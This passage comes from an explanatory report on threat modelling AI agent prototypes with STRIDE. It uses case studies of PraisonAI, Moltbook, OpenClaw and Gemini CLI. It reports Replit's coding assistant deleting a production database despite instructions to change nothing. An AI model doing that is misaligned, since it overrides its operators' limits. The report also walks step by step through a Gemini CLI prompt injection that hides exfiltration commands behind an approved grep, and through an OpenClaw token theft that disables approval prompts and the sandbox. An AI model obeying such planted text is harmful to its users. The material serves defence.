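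Those users may have assumed that the platform would handle security. Twenty of Hermann and colleagues' 26 participants said that companies rely on the secure practices of their frameworks and service providers. If each side leaves security to the other, nobody does the analysis. The Dutch interviews contain a similar warning about assuming that another team will handle a problem.

Connecting another tool takes far less effort than analysing it. Connecting a calendar to the office assistant, for example, added at least 21 STRIDE prompts to the list. The code that connects a tool can be short, so a developer who adds several in an afternoon may not notice how much the list has grown.

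Some developers improvise precautions instead of doing a formal analysis. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of people who use AI coding assistants, found that in the absence of formal guidance, they restricted the assistant's permissions, wrote configuration files to constrain it, and reviewed its changes one at a time. Some asked the AI about remaining security problems once the feature worked. The study described these habits as effective where developers used them, but less experienced participants mostly had none. Asking the AI at the end can catch a missing check in the code, but by then the developer has already decided which data the program can reach.

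Teams might also be discouraged because prompt injection has no complete fix, and listing a threat that nobody can eliminate may seem pointless. This explanation is also conjecture. Kohnfelder and Garg allow a team to leave a denial-of-service threat open if it records the reason, and the same approach applies to prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) also describes ways to reduce the risk. It applies a set of designs to ten kinds of agent, aiming for meaningful protection without restricting the agents too much. Choosing among such designs is much easier before the team has built the agent around a single model that reads all the input and can take every action.

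Of the reasons teams skip threat modelling, the belief that a prototype is temporary is the hardest to document. The playground's designers believed something similar, since they expected someone to add the safeguards at a later stage. It is unknown how many agent prototypes go into regular use without passing through that stage.

### What the law asks of a prototype

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes some allowance for unfinished software. It covers software and devices that connect to other devices or to a network, if a company supplies them commercially, even free of charge. From December 2027, when most of the Act's duties apply, manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks and use the results from planning through to maintenance. STRIDE is one way to do this, but the Act doesn't prescribe a method.

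A manufacturer may still release a test version that doesn't comply, but only for as long as the testing requires and with a visible notice that it does not comply and is only for testing. A product that stays in "beta" for years while customers depend on it would probably not qualify. The Act's preamble says that manufacturers should release such versions only after a risk assessment, and should meet the security requirements as far as possible. The preamble guides interpretation and doesn't create a duty by itself, but it shows that lawmakers expected manufacturers to analyse a beta's risks even if it lacked some protections. An assistant that people use only through a website may fall outside the Act, which covers remote services mainly where a product depends on them.

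The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Trying the office assistant on invented emails inside the company would be exempt, but a public preview probably wouldn't be, whatever the team called it.

The AI Act's specific cybersecurity requirements apply to high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, so a system covered by the Act doesn't automatically need a written threat model. An ordinary office assistant probably falls into neither group. An agent that screens job applicants, like the recruitment system in the NCSC's prompt injection example, would usually count as high-risk because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

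Data protection law may affect a prototype sooner. The General Data Protection Regulation has no exemption for betas. It requires an organisation that handles personal data to choose security measures that suit the risk, and to consider data protection when designing the processing. These duties begin when the team connects the assistant to a real mailbox, even if the only user is a colleague, because the mailbox contains other people's messages.

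### When is it reasonable to wait?

The best argument for postponing a threat model is that most of the early work may be wasted. If a team builds ten prototypes, keeps one, and needs ten hours to analyse each, analysing them all at the start takes 100 hours, 90 of them on designs it throws away. Waiting until it has chosen one reduces the analysis to ten hours. This makes sense as long as late repairs to the surviving prototype take less than 90 hours and nobody is harmed in the meantime.

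An early analysis can also be poor. Cruzes and colleagues mention student projects in which teams played a threat-modelling card game near the start, before it was clear what the design and code would look like. Verreydt and colleagues' interviewees found that the scope was vague if they started too early and too large if they started too late. A prototype may also show that users never want the assistant to search company documents. The team can then delete the index, which removes every threat to it. If security experts are scarce, an hour of their time probably prevents more harm on a live payment system than on an experiment.

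This argument works best when a successful attack on the prototype would do no damage. The office assistant could run on a mailbox of invented messages, with a test account that can't send mail outside the company, on a machine that holds no other credentials. An injected instruction could still make it misbehave, but it would have no secrets to leak and couldn't email anyone outside the company, and the team would learn something from the attack.

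The argument fails once the prototype handles real data, which can happen well before a release. If a developer connects the assistant to their own work email account, anyone who knows the address can send text to the model. The mailbox may also contain contracts and password-reset links. Most of the threats to the finished product therefore already apply to the prototype, even though it has only one user and hasn't launched publicly.

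Opening a prototype to more people can expose its weaknesses quickly. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), 20 AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with early agents that had memory, tools and outside communication, and found at least ten significant security breaches. Ordinary users would probably have found fewer, because the organisers had invited the researchers to try to break the agents, but a public release also lets people with worse intentions try.

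Teams that wait also assume they will return to the analysis. The teams Cruzes and colleagues studied struggled to find the time, and Verreydt and colleagues quote someone who discovered "quite insurmountable problems in the software" after a late session. If the office assistant's single model reads strangers' email and also holds the credentials for sending mail, separating those roles later could require rebuilding much of the product, which could use up the 90 hours saved in the example.

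Some damage can't be repaired. Even if the team replaces the code, it can't recall a confidential message the prototype has sent. If the team copies the prototype's memory into the finished product, it may also copy a false note an attacker planted months earlier.

A team that postpones the analysis should therefore tie it to a specific event. Connecting the first real mailbox, adding the first user outside the team and granting the first permission to send or delete something are all better triggers than the release date. Most of the 77 prompts can wait until one of these events, but the team has to decide at the start what the prototype may access, because that determines whether waiting is safe.

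## Which flaws reach users when an agent prototype ships without a threat model?

PraisonAI, Moltbook, OpenClaw and Gemini CLI all reached users with a serious security flaw. It is unknown whether any of their teams wrote a threat model first, so the four cases can't prove that skipping one caused the flaws. They can be used to test what a STRIDE session would have added, though hindsight biases the test somewhat in STRIDE's favour, because a question such as "Could a stranger pose as the user?" looks obvious once the flaw is public. A session also helps only if the diagram includes the faulty part and the team acts on what it finds. In two of the four cases, one of those conditions would probably not have been met.

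### PraisonAI: authentication off by default

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building teams of agents, includes a small web server that lets other programs start the agents over a network. According to *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-44338 in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, this server had authentication switched off by default, so its token check approved every caller. The server also listened on 0.0.0.0, so it accepted connections from any network the machine was on.

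Anyone who could reach the server could list its agents and start the workflow the operator had set up. Callers couldn't give the agents new instructions because the server ignored the text of the request, so the damage depended on what the workflow did. If it emailed a report to customers, a stranger could send the report a hundred times at the operator's expense.

The advisory lists more than 300 affected releases, from version 2.5.6 to 4.6.33. It gives no release date for 2.5.6, so it is unclear how long users were exposed, and the number of open servers is also unknown. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, reports that the security company Sysdig saw someone scanning for the flaw less than four hours after GitHub's database listed it on 11 May. That figure somewhat overstates how quickly attackers acted, because the record that GCVE (2026) reproduces had been public since 8 May. According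 to Sysdig's account in The Hacker News (2026), the scanner requested the list of agents, which confirmed that the server was open, but did not try to start a workflow.

A STRIDE review would almost certainly have found this flaw. The server is a process, and the chart requires checking every process for spoofing, which here means asking how the server identifies callers. The developers must already have considered that question, because they wrote the authentication switch. Leaving it off is reasonable when testing agents on a laptop that accepts no outside connections, but PraisonAI's sample configuration combined disabled authentication with an open network address. A diagram would have shown both settings together. A newer command for starting the server accepts connections only from the same machine by default and supports a key, so the team was also able to build the safer design. How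 the team reviewed the older server is unknown.

### Moltbook: a public key to every table

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and send each other messages. Agents read its posts, so a flaw in the site can reach them even though the site itself isn't an agent. It opened on 28 January 2026, and three days later researchers at the cloud security company Wiz reported that they could read and change its entire production database.

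Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* traces the flaw to the site's use of Supabase, a hosted database service that web pages can query directly. Each page contains a key that any visitor can find. This is safe if the database has row-level security, rules that limit which records each requester can read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave anyone access to about 4.75 million records. They included 1.5 million tokens for controlling agents' accounts, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. In some conversations, agents had shared keys to OpenAI accounts.

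A designer used to older websites might have drawn the browser connecting to a web server, and only the web server connecting to the database. An accurate diagram shows a flow directly from a stranger's browser to the database, and the STRIDE chart lists tampering and information disclosure as threats to both the flow and the database. The team would therefore probably have noticed the flaw by using STRIDE, but they could still have dismissed it too soon by answering, correctly, that the database requires a key. To confirm the flaw, someone had to take the key from the page and request another user's record, which Wiz did within minutes.

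Moltbook repaired its database in several rounds, but checking each table for both disclosure and tampering would have found all the flaws at the start. Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and 83 minutes later Moltbook had secured three tables, including those for agents and their owners. It then secured messages and votes. Wiz found that it could still edit every post, which would have let an attacker plant instructions for thousands of agents to read. After Moltbook blocked that, Wiz found another exposed table with 29,631 email addresses. Moltbook made the last repair at 01:00 the next day.

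The chart's check for denial of service might also have revealed that nothing limited how many agents one person could register. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents.

Moltbook's founder said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" and that AI had turned his vision of the architecture into a working site. That statement doesn't show whether he or the AI considered the threats. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly independently found the same misconfiguration. It is unknown whether anyone with malicious intentions also found it before the repair.

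### OpenClaw: a link that gave away the token

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and message through apps such as WhatsApp. Peter Steinberger first released it as Clawdbot in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. Its central component, the gateway, routes messages and checks credentials. Users manage it through a control page in their browser.

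GCVE's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' advisory on CVE-2026-25253. The control page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it, immediately connected, and sent the user's stored token. A malicious link could therefore make the page send the token to an attacker.

The token alone would not let an outsider connect to a gateway that accepts connections only from its own computer. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), by the company that reported the flaw, describes a way around this. The victim only had to visit a malicious page, which could connect to the gateway through the victim's browser because the gateway didn't check which website had opened a connection. The stolen token also allowed changes to OpenClaw's safety settings, so the attacker could switch off the approval prompts, move commands out of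 the sandbox, and then run any command on the computer.

A second team, at the company Ethiack, had found the same flaw. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) describes how Ethiack's automated testing agent discovered it on 26 January 2026. Ethiack reported it that evening, and the maintainers merged a fix two days later. They released the fixed version on 30 January (The Hacker News, 2026). The advisory marks every earlier version as vulnerable, so the flaw may have been there for about two months.

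By then, over 100,000 developers were using OpenClaw, according to depthfirst, and CyberInsider reported that the number of instances had risen from 1,000 to more than 21,000 in the last week of January. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* found no confirmed widespread exploitation.

The team could have caught this flaw with STRIDE. If they had drawn the control page and the gateway as separate processes, checking for spoofing would have led them to consider a false gateway. Michael Howard's customer had the same problem with its unauthenticated monitoring devices. But a team checking one part at a time might still have approved reading an address, connecting and sending a token, because, as depthfirst notes, each is safe "in isolation".

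The maintainers' threat model suggests that the control page might not have been on the diagram. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026) is dated 4 February, five days after the fixed version came out, and uses data flow diagrams and MITRE's catalogue of attacks rather than STRIDE. It lists six flows, which connect the messaging apps, gateway, agent, tools, outside websites and a marketplace for add-ons called skills. None connects the control page to the gateway. The entry on token theft covers malware, unauthorised access to the device and exposed backups, but not a malicious link. The maintainers may have left out the link because they had just fixed that flaw, but a later version still has the same six flows. A STRIDE session based on this diagram would probably have missed the flaw, because STRIDE-per-element only covers elements that are in the diagram.

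It is unknown whether the maintainers had an earlier threat model. The February document did record some serious weaknesses. For example, it listed attacks that bypass the command approval list as high risk, citing "No command sanitization". The maintainers had therefore documented this threat but not yet fixed it.

### Gemini CLI: a trusted command with a hidden second half

Google released Gemini CLI, an agent that explores and writes code from the command line, on 25 June 2025. Two days later, the security company Tracebit reported that it could make the agent run hidden commands on a user's computer. Gemini CLI asked for permission before running a command, but the attack got round that:

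1. The attacker puts instructions deep inside the text of a well-known software licence in a project's README. A developer will recognise the licence and stop reading, while the model receives the whole file.
2. The user asks Gemini CLI to explain the project. The instructions make the model request a harmless text search with the command *grep*, and the user chooses to allow *grep* for the rest of the session.
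3. The model requests another search with a second command attached, which sends the computer's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords, to the attacker.
4. Gemini CLI's check recognises the whole line as *grep* and runs it without asking. A long run of spaces pushes the second command out of view.

This attack worked in the default configuration. Tracebit demonstrated it but reported no victims, and the number of people who used the vulnerable versions is unknown. Several other researchers independently found the faulty command check within the first month. The local log seemed to contain users' own requests but not the agent's tool calls, which is a repudiation threat in STRIDE's terms, so users would have had difficulty finding out whether an attacker had exploited the flaw.

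A threat-modelling session would probably have raised the broad threat. The README is a data store that a stranger can write to, and the program that runs commands is a process, so a team following the chart would have checked for elevation of privilege. The team could then have answered that the user approves commands and that a sandbox limits the damage. That answer is plausible because Google, commenting on Tracebit's report, described a security model centred on sandboxing, with a permanent red warning for anyone who ran the program without a sandbox. However, the program ran without a sandbox by default.

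Google had evidently thought about dangerous commands before Tracebit published its report, although it is unknown whether Google wrote a threat model before the release. Google first rated Tracebit's report as low severity and did not raise it to a much higher rating until 26 days later, which suggests that an earlier warning might not have led to a repair. If a working attack did not seem urgent, an abstract entry in a list of threats might not have either. This is plausible because OpenClaw's maintainers recorded a similar weakness in command approval and left it open.

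STRIDE is also too coarse to find the faulty comparison in the command check. Finding it takes a code review or a test that attaches a second command to an approved one. A STRIDE session could still have helped the team decide where to test, by identifying the command check as the only protection left when the sandbox was off. Tracebit found that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude both analysed commands more carefully and did not appear to be vulnerable.

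### Advisory counts

Four cases are too few to show which flaws are common. OWASP's 2026 report on agentic security covers more products and draws on published vulnerabilities, vendors' advisories and breach reports, whereas the 2025 edition listed plausible threats. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP tracked 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents. The workflow platform n8n had the most security advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22, AutoGPT with 15, Dify with 13 and Roo-Code with 11.

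These counts are only weak evidence for Help Net Security's view that coding agents are the centre of the problem. Coding agents make up more than half of the tracked projects, so they would lead many totals even if they were no less secure than the rest. Of the 118 advisories for the five leading projects, 33 are for the two coding agents and 85 are for platforms for building workflows and agents.

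The ranking is an even poorer guide to which product is safest. An advisory exists because someone found and reported a flaw, and a maintainer or database published it. A popular project attracts more researchers, and a careful company may publish flaws that another would fix quietly. Claude Code's 22 advisories could therefore reflect weak code, close scrutiny, open disclosure or some of each. A project may have no advisories because no outside group like Tracebit has examined it.

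Flaws are also recorded differently for different kinds of product. Moltbook exposed 1.5 million tokens, but Wiz's report mentions no CVE number, and a count of advisories by code repository could easily omit a flaw in a website's settings. PraisonAI's unsafe default received two CVE numbers. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-47393* (2026) lists a second one for the program that generates new servers. A fair comparison of projects would have to adjust for their age, size, number of users and disclosure policy, and weight each flaw by its severity.

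Two of the flaws in OWASP's report closely resemble those in Gemini CLI and OpenClaw, which makes the individual flaws more useful than the totals. In the code editor Cursor, an attacker could poison the agent's environment so that an approved command such as *git branch* did something harmful. Like Gemini CLI, Cursor treated a command's name as proof of what it would do. In Codex, the agent's own output could change the limits of its sandbox, much as OpenClaw's token could switch off OpenClaw's safeguards. A team could add both flaws to its list of known attacks and check whether any safeguard can be changed by the thing it restrains.

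Even a careful analysis before release would miss some flaws. In March 2026, attackers put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a library that many agent frameworks use to call language models. People downloaded the malicious versions nearly 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. A team could have planned for a compromised library, for example by delaying updates, but a diagram of its own product would not have revealed that LiteLLM had been compromised.

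### How prototype defaults persist

A default setting is easy to change while the software's author is its only user, but once others have installed it, each copy may need attention. A change to OpenClaw's defaults would have had to reach about 1,000 instances at the start of the last week of January and more than 21,000 by the end of it. Branquinho describes servers from that period with open ports, control panels on the public internet and "temporary" settings that nobody had changed back.

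PraisonAI also kept an insecure default in one program after fixing it elsewhere. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026) covers the program that generates a new server for each user. That program left authentication off until version 4.6.40, six version numbers after the one that fixed the original flaw. The second advisory's severity score is 9.8 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the first, partly because it describes the generated server as running agents on caller-supplied input. Users could turn authentication on, but they had to know about the option, and the program gave no warning if they left it off.

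Upgrading PraisonAI may not protect everyone who used its generator. The generator writes the authentication setting into the new server's source code, so a server generated in April would presumably keep the old setting until its owner edited the file or generated it again.

For all four products, the immediate repair was fairly small:

| Product | Repair | Time from report to fix | What the repair could not settle |
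|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI | Require authentication | Unknown | Servers that users had already generated |
| Moltbook | Add access rules to each table | About three hours | Keys that someone may have copied earlier |
| OpenClaw | Ask the user before connecting to a new gateway | Four days to a release | One token's authority over both the agent and its safeguards |
| Gemini CLI | Check and display the whole command | 28 days | The model may still follow instructions in a file |

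The times reflect both how quickly a team responded and how hard the work was. Google needed only two days once it had raised the severity of Tracebit's report. The times also don't include the work left to users. Moltbook could close public access to its tables in an evening, but the OpenAI keys in its private messages stayed valid until their owners learned of the exposure and replaced them.

Flaws in how parts share authority are much harder to repair. OpenClaw's February threat model rated credential theft by a malicious skill as critical because skills run with all the agent's privileges. A later version, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, describes considerable progress on screening, as the marketplace now examines the code of new skills, reviews them with a language model and can scan them for viruses. But no sandbox separates installed skills from the agent's privileges, and the document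 still lists sandboxing as an urgent recommendation.

Much of this is probably because screening skills is easier than isolating them. The marketplace can screen a skill without changing how it runs. To isolate skills, the maintainers would have to decide which files, accounts and network connections each one needs, and existing skills that rely on broader access could stop working. The later version also refers to a policy that excludes some situations from vulnerability reports, including people who don't trust each other sharing one gateway. That is a legitimate limit on a personal assistant's purpose, but a company that wanted to give OpenClaw to a whole department would have to run separate gateways or rebuild the shared part.

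Limiting an agent's authority also protects against accidents. Help Net Security recounts OWASP's example of a coding assistant at the software company Replit, which deleted a production database in 2025 despite instructions to change nothing. A read-only credential would have prevented the deletion.

It might take an afternoon to stop the office assistant's chat window from loading outside images, the route that EchoLeak used. But if the prototype's tool server opens every mailbox with one company-wide password, the team has to replace it with a separate token from each employee and make the orchestrator choose the right one for every request. The team also has to add an owner to each item in the shared memory and check that owner whenever the assistant retrieves a note. Notes from the prototype may not record whose mail they came from, in which case the team would have to delete them or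 risk showing one employee's correspondence to another.

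## How much threat modelling can a prototype team do in hours or days?

In half a day, a small team can find some of the serious threats to its product, but experiments with STRIDE suggest that it will miss many others. The team therefore has to choose carefully where to look, and it also needs some safeguards that work against threats it hasn't identified.

### What STRIDE finds and misses

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, describes how ten teams of master's students, 41 people in all, analysed a newspaper publisher's online system after three lectures. Their diagrams had 14 elements on average. The average team worked for 25 person-hours, about half of them spent finding threats and half writing them up. The average team found 21 real threats, reported five incorrect ones and overlooked 39. Average precision was 81% and average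 recall was 36%.

Finding one real threat took about 33 minutes of one person's time. The office assistant's diagram has 23 elements and 77 threat prompts. If every prompt led to one real threat, finding them all at that rate would take about 42 person-hours, or 14 hours of meetings for a team of three. This is only a rough estimate, because many prompts lead to nothing and some lead to several threats.

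Scandariato and colleagues found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it identified. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. The students rated most of the work as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. A team may therefore finish its list without trouble and still have an incomplete one.

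The study measured omissions against a catalogue of threats to conventional software, so the 36% figure can't be assumed to apply to agents. A team analysing an agent might do worse, because that catalogue predates attacks such as memory poisoning.

Shorter sessions produce shorter and less accurate lists of threats. Mbaka and Tuma gave 22 student teams, nearly all of them pairs, about two hours. The teams averaged between five and six correct threats and about ten incorrect ones. Strict marking explains part of the incorrect count, since a threat without a description was marked incorrect and at least two teams submitted many of those. In the experiment they were repeating, larger teams had about four hours. Those teams averaged 12 or 14 correct threats, depending on the variant of STRIDE, and about 60% of the threats they reported were correct.

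### Looking first at what matters most

A count of threats gives a trivial threat the same weight as a disastrous one. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary STRIDE-per-element with eSTRIDE, an extended version that some of them had devised to find the serious threats first. Two teams at a vehicle maker analysed a phone app that lets drivers update a truck's software.

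With ordinary STRIDE, a team checks every element and ranks the threats afterwards. With eSTRIDE, it starts by listing what it wants to protect and rating how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter for each item. For the truck's software, integrity matters most, so the team follows the software from the company's server to the truck and looks for ways to alter it along the way. It can skip information disclosure and denial of service there, but usually still has to consider spoofing and elevation of privilege, because either could help an attacker alter the software.

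In an extended version of *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues added two teams with little security background at a company that develops and tests self-driving technology.

| Company and method | People | Time | Correct threats | High-priority threats | Incorrect or too vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle maker, STRIDE | 3 | 3 h 50 min | 12 | 4 | 15 |
| Vehicle maker, eSTRIDE | 4 | 5 h 10 min | 13 | 8 | 0 |
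| Self-driving company, STRIDE | 3 | 7 h | 40 | 6 | 12 |
| Self-driving company, eSTRIDE | 3 | 5 h 45 min | 32 | 15 | 14 |

At both companies, the eSTRIDE team found at least twice as many high-priority threats as the STRIDE team. At the vehicle maker, however, the eSTRIDE team had an extra member and took longer. Finding each high-priority threat there took 2.9 person-hours with STRIDE and 2.6 with eSTRIDE, almost no difference. At the self-driving company, it took 3.5 person-hours with STRIDE and just over one with eSTRIDE, so most of the evidence that eSTRIDE saves effort comes from a single pair of teams.

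The vehicle maker's STRIDE team described some threats vaguely. It wrote, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked", without discussing how. The eSTRIDE team described what an attacker could collect from the app and what it would give them access to. The 2019 paper left vague entries out of its calculation and gave the STRIDE team a precision of 100%. The extended paper counted them as incorrect, which reduced the figure to about 40%. The lower figure is more realistic for developers, who can't fix a threat without knowing how it could happen.

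The novices also had trouble ranking threats. The researchers agreed with only 32% of the priorities that the self-driving company's STRIDE team assigned, compared with 73% at the vehicle maker. They lowered half of the novices' ratings. A prototype team without a security expert might do better to follow Beyer's suggestion and start from the few outcomes it most wants to prevent.

These results come from four teams, none of which analysed an agent. The researchers had an interest in eSTRIDE, and they judged which threats were correct and important, with help from the companies' experts. The times also leave out three to five hours of training. Whichever method is better, the two teams at the self-driving company found quite different threats. Tuma and colleagues report that they found 58 different real threats between them but had only 14 in common. Even the eSTRIDE team missed two high-priority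 threats that the other team found. A second pair of people working independently may therefore find more new threats than the first pair would with extra hours.

### A half-day session on the office assistant

Suppose three developers have one afternoon before they let colleagues try the office assistant. They can borrow eSTRIDE's main idea and concentrate on the places where other people's text can influence a consequential action. The times below are planned rather than measured.

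1. **Draw the system (60 minutes).** Tuma and colleagues' teams needed between 15 minutes and almost two hours for a basic diagram, so a time limit helps. The drawing should show what the prototype does today and leave out planned features.
2. **Mark the drawing (15 minutes).** The developers agree on two outcomes to prevent: a confidential document reaching an outsider, and one employee reading another's mail. In one colour they mark text that somebody else could have written, which here means emails, indexed documents, tool descriptions and notes based on any of these. In another colour they mark the actions with consequences: sending mail, saving a note, and displaying an answer, which can contain a link or image.
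3. **Apply the six categories to each marked action (90 minutes).** Three actions and six categories make 18 questions, at five minutes each, instead of 77 prompts.
4. **Check the ordinary entrances (20 minutes).** For each of the three processes, the developers ask who can connect to it and how it identifies them. For each of the four data stores, they ask who can read or change it.
5. **Decide what to do (45 minutes).** Each threat gets a control, a note of the remaining risk, or both.

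For the action of sending mail, the questions in step 3 might be:

- Spoofing: could the message go through a server that only claims to be the mail tool?
- Tampering: could an email change the recipient or the text?
- Repudiation: could anyone establish afterwards who wanted the message sent?
- Information disclosure: what is the most sensitive thing the message could contain?
- Denial of service: could the assistant send the message a thousand times?
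- Elevation of privilege: could it send from an account that the user has no right to use?

Step 4 takes little time, but skipping it would be a mistake. PraisonAI's server accepted any caller, and anyone with a public key could get records from Moltbook's database. Neither flaw required malicious text to reach a model, so a team that looked only at prompt injection could have missed both.

The afternoon might produce a table like this one:

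| Threat | Category | Decision for the prototype | Risk the team accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant reveal a contract | Information disclosure | The assistant sends mail only to colleagues and writes drafts for anyone else. The chat window loads no outside images and shows links as plain text. | The contract may reach the wrong colleague, or a user may send a bad draft |
| One employee's request opens another's mailbox | Elevation of privilege | Each user gets a separate token for their own mail | Injected text can still misuse that user's mail |
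| An email plants a false note that affects later tasks | Tampering | Long-term memory stays off | Users have to repeat their preferences |
| A newly added server offers an impostor mail tool | Spoofing | The orchestrator accepts one named server and a fixed set of tools | An attacker might take over the approved server |
| Nobody can tell whether a user or an email caused a message | Repudiation | The orchestrator logs the source of each text and every full tool call, where the agent's tools can't reach | The log can't prove which of several emails the model followed |
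| A retry loop uses up the shared budget | Denial of service | The orchestrator stops at $2 per task and $20 per user per day | Some long tasks stop unfinished |

The table lists six threats, about as many as Mbaka and Tuma's pairs found in two hours, so it is a realistic result but probably an incomplete one. Several of its decisions help with threats that the developers missed, because they remove an ability instead of blocking one attack. For example, switching off the memory removes nine of the original 77 prompts, regardless of which threats are behind them.

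Someone accountable for the consequences needs to agree to the last column. A developer may think it acceptable for a contract to reach the wrong colleague, but the head of the legal department may not.

The team also has to write down which changes require it to revisit the analysis, mainly new tools, new data and new users. If someone connects a calendar, the assistant can send invitations, so the developers ask the six questions about that action. They also have to review their earlier answers, because outsiders can write text in invitations. Connecting the personnel files doesn't change what the assistant can do, but it makes every possible leak more serious. If customers join the trial, "the wrong colleague" in the first row could become a competitor.

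A second day is probably better spent checking this work than lengthening the list. Two people who missed the first session could repeat step 3 without seeing the table. The others could test the decisions by requesting a colleague's mailbox with their own token, or by emailing the assistant a harmless instruction to send a message to an outside address.

### Two rules that take minutes

A team that can't spare an afternoon could start with a rule about which abilities not to combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content that gets such an agent to send the data out, and removing any one of the three prevents that attack.

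Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from an example called Email-Bot, which reads messages from various senders, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. It could almost be the office assistant. Meta's rule is that, until software can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
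- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes state or communicates externally

Meta's rule also covers changing state, which means altering something outside the conversation. This matters because an agent that can delete files but can't send anything out lacks one part of Willison's combination, yet an injected instruction could still make it destroy a company's records.

The two rules can lead to different conclusions about the same design. Under the decisions in the table, the office assistant sends nothing to outsiders without a user's help, so it largely avoids the lethal trifecta. But it still reads strangers' mail, has access to private documents and sends messages to colleagues, so it has all three of Meta's properties. The assistant could satisfy the Rule of Two by just showing its drafts in the chat window and leaving all sending to the user.

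Both rules deal with prompt injection and leave out much of STRIDE:

| Category | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What a team could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Not covered | Not covered | A stranger starts the agent through a server with no login |
| Tampering | Only as a step towards a leak | Covers changes that injected text causes | Faulty code corrupts the agent's records |
| Repudiation | Not covered | Not covered | The log doesn't show who approved a message |
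| Information disclosure | Covers leaks to outsiders | Covers leaks to outsiders | One employee's saved note appears in another's answer |
| Denial of service | Not covered | Only where injected text causes damage | A retry loop spends the month's budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Only as a step towards a leak | Covers actions that injected text causes | An employee asks an over-privileged agent for everyone's salary |

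Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe". That label is too generous. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database with no attacker involved, because it had access to the database and permission to change it. An agent that reads strangers' mail and private files but can't act could still give its user a false summary.

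The phrase "within a session" also leaves a gap if the agent has a memory. Suppose the assistant reads a web page in one session and saves a note, without access to any private data. In the next session it reads only the user's own files and sends mail, but it also retrieves the note. Each session seems to have two properties, but whoever wrote the web page can influence the second session through the note. The team can close the gap by treating recalled notes as untrustworthy input unless it knows where they came from.

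Even so, these rules are a good use of ten minutes. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos writes that agents in businesses often have all three parts of the trifecta. This is a vendor's impression, not a count, but it fits the office assistant, which needs all three for its basic purpose. For such an agent, the team can use a rule only to identify that there is a problem. It still needs something like the half-day session to decide which ability to restrict and how to handle the other categories.

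### Can software write the threat model?

A language model can turn a product description into a list of threats within minutes. STRIDE GPT, an open-source program, does this under the six STRIDE headings. Grofsky (2025) developed and evaluated AegisShield, which also uses STRIDE and consults public databases of current vulnerabilities and attacks. Grofsky designed it for small organisations that lack money and security staff, so it suits teams that release prototypes without a threat model.

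Grofsky compared more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 threats from 15 published case studies. He reports three main results:

- The generated threats were significantly easier to read.
- Their meaning was close to that of threats written by experts.
- AegisShield matched 85.4% of them to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods.

These metrics don't measure precision or recall. A clear description can be wrong about the system. Two threats can be similar in meaning when only one is useful, as with the vehicle maker's two descriptions of data theft from a phone. A matching ATT&CK technique shows that attackers use such a method somewhere, but not that it would work on the product being modelled. The unmatched 14.6% might be mistakes, or they might be threats too new for the catalogue, which would be more interesting for an agent.

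Tools can also generate too many threats to review quickly. Grofsky's 8,000 generated threats work out to about 33 for each one from experts, although repeated runs on the same cases probably account for much of that. If a program gave the office assistant's developers 100 threats and they spent five minutes on each, the review would take more than eight hours, twice as long as the half-day session. They would also need to know enough to reject the wrong ones. Some users in ThreatModeler's survey complained about this checking, but that is weak evidence about such tools in general because ThreatModeler sells an alternative to the methods they used.

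A language model can still save a team work by drafting threat descriptions from rough notes. Scandariato and colleagues' students spent about half their time writing threats up. The model can also suggest attacks that newcomers haven't heard of. Developers would get the most from it by finishing their own table first, then asking for a few threats missing from it, each with the flow the attacker would use and the resulting harm. If they asked for the model's list first, they could spend the afternoon judging its suggestions instead of examining their product.

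Other tools are meant to keep the analysis up to date. The Cloud Security Alliance has published an article about one, TITO, which runs in the build pipeline, the automated steps that test and package new code. A tool in that position could detect a new mail function and prompt the team to revisit its threat model. It wouldn't detect changes that bypass the pipeline, such as an outside MCP server altering its tools or an administrator giving the agent a token with more permissions.

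Generated threat models therefore weaken the excuse that a team has no time to list threats, but they do less to reduce the time needed to fix them. The teams that Cruzes and colleagues studied worried about that repair time, and OpenClaw's maintainers had a written list of serious weaknesses they hadn't yet repaired. A list of 100 unranked threats could make the problem worse, because nobody will schedule 100 repairs before a demonstration. A team is more likely to change the product if it lists six threats and records a decision beside each.

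### Releasing less, to fewer people

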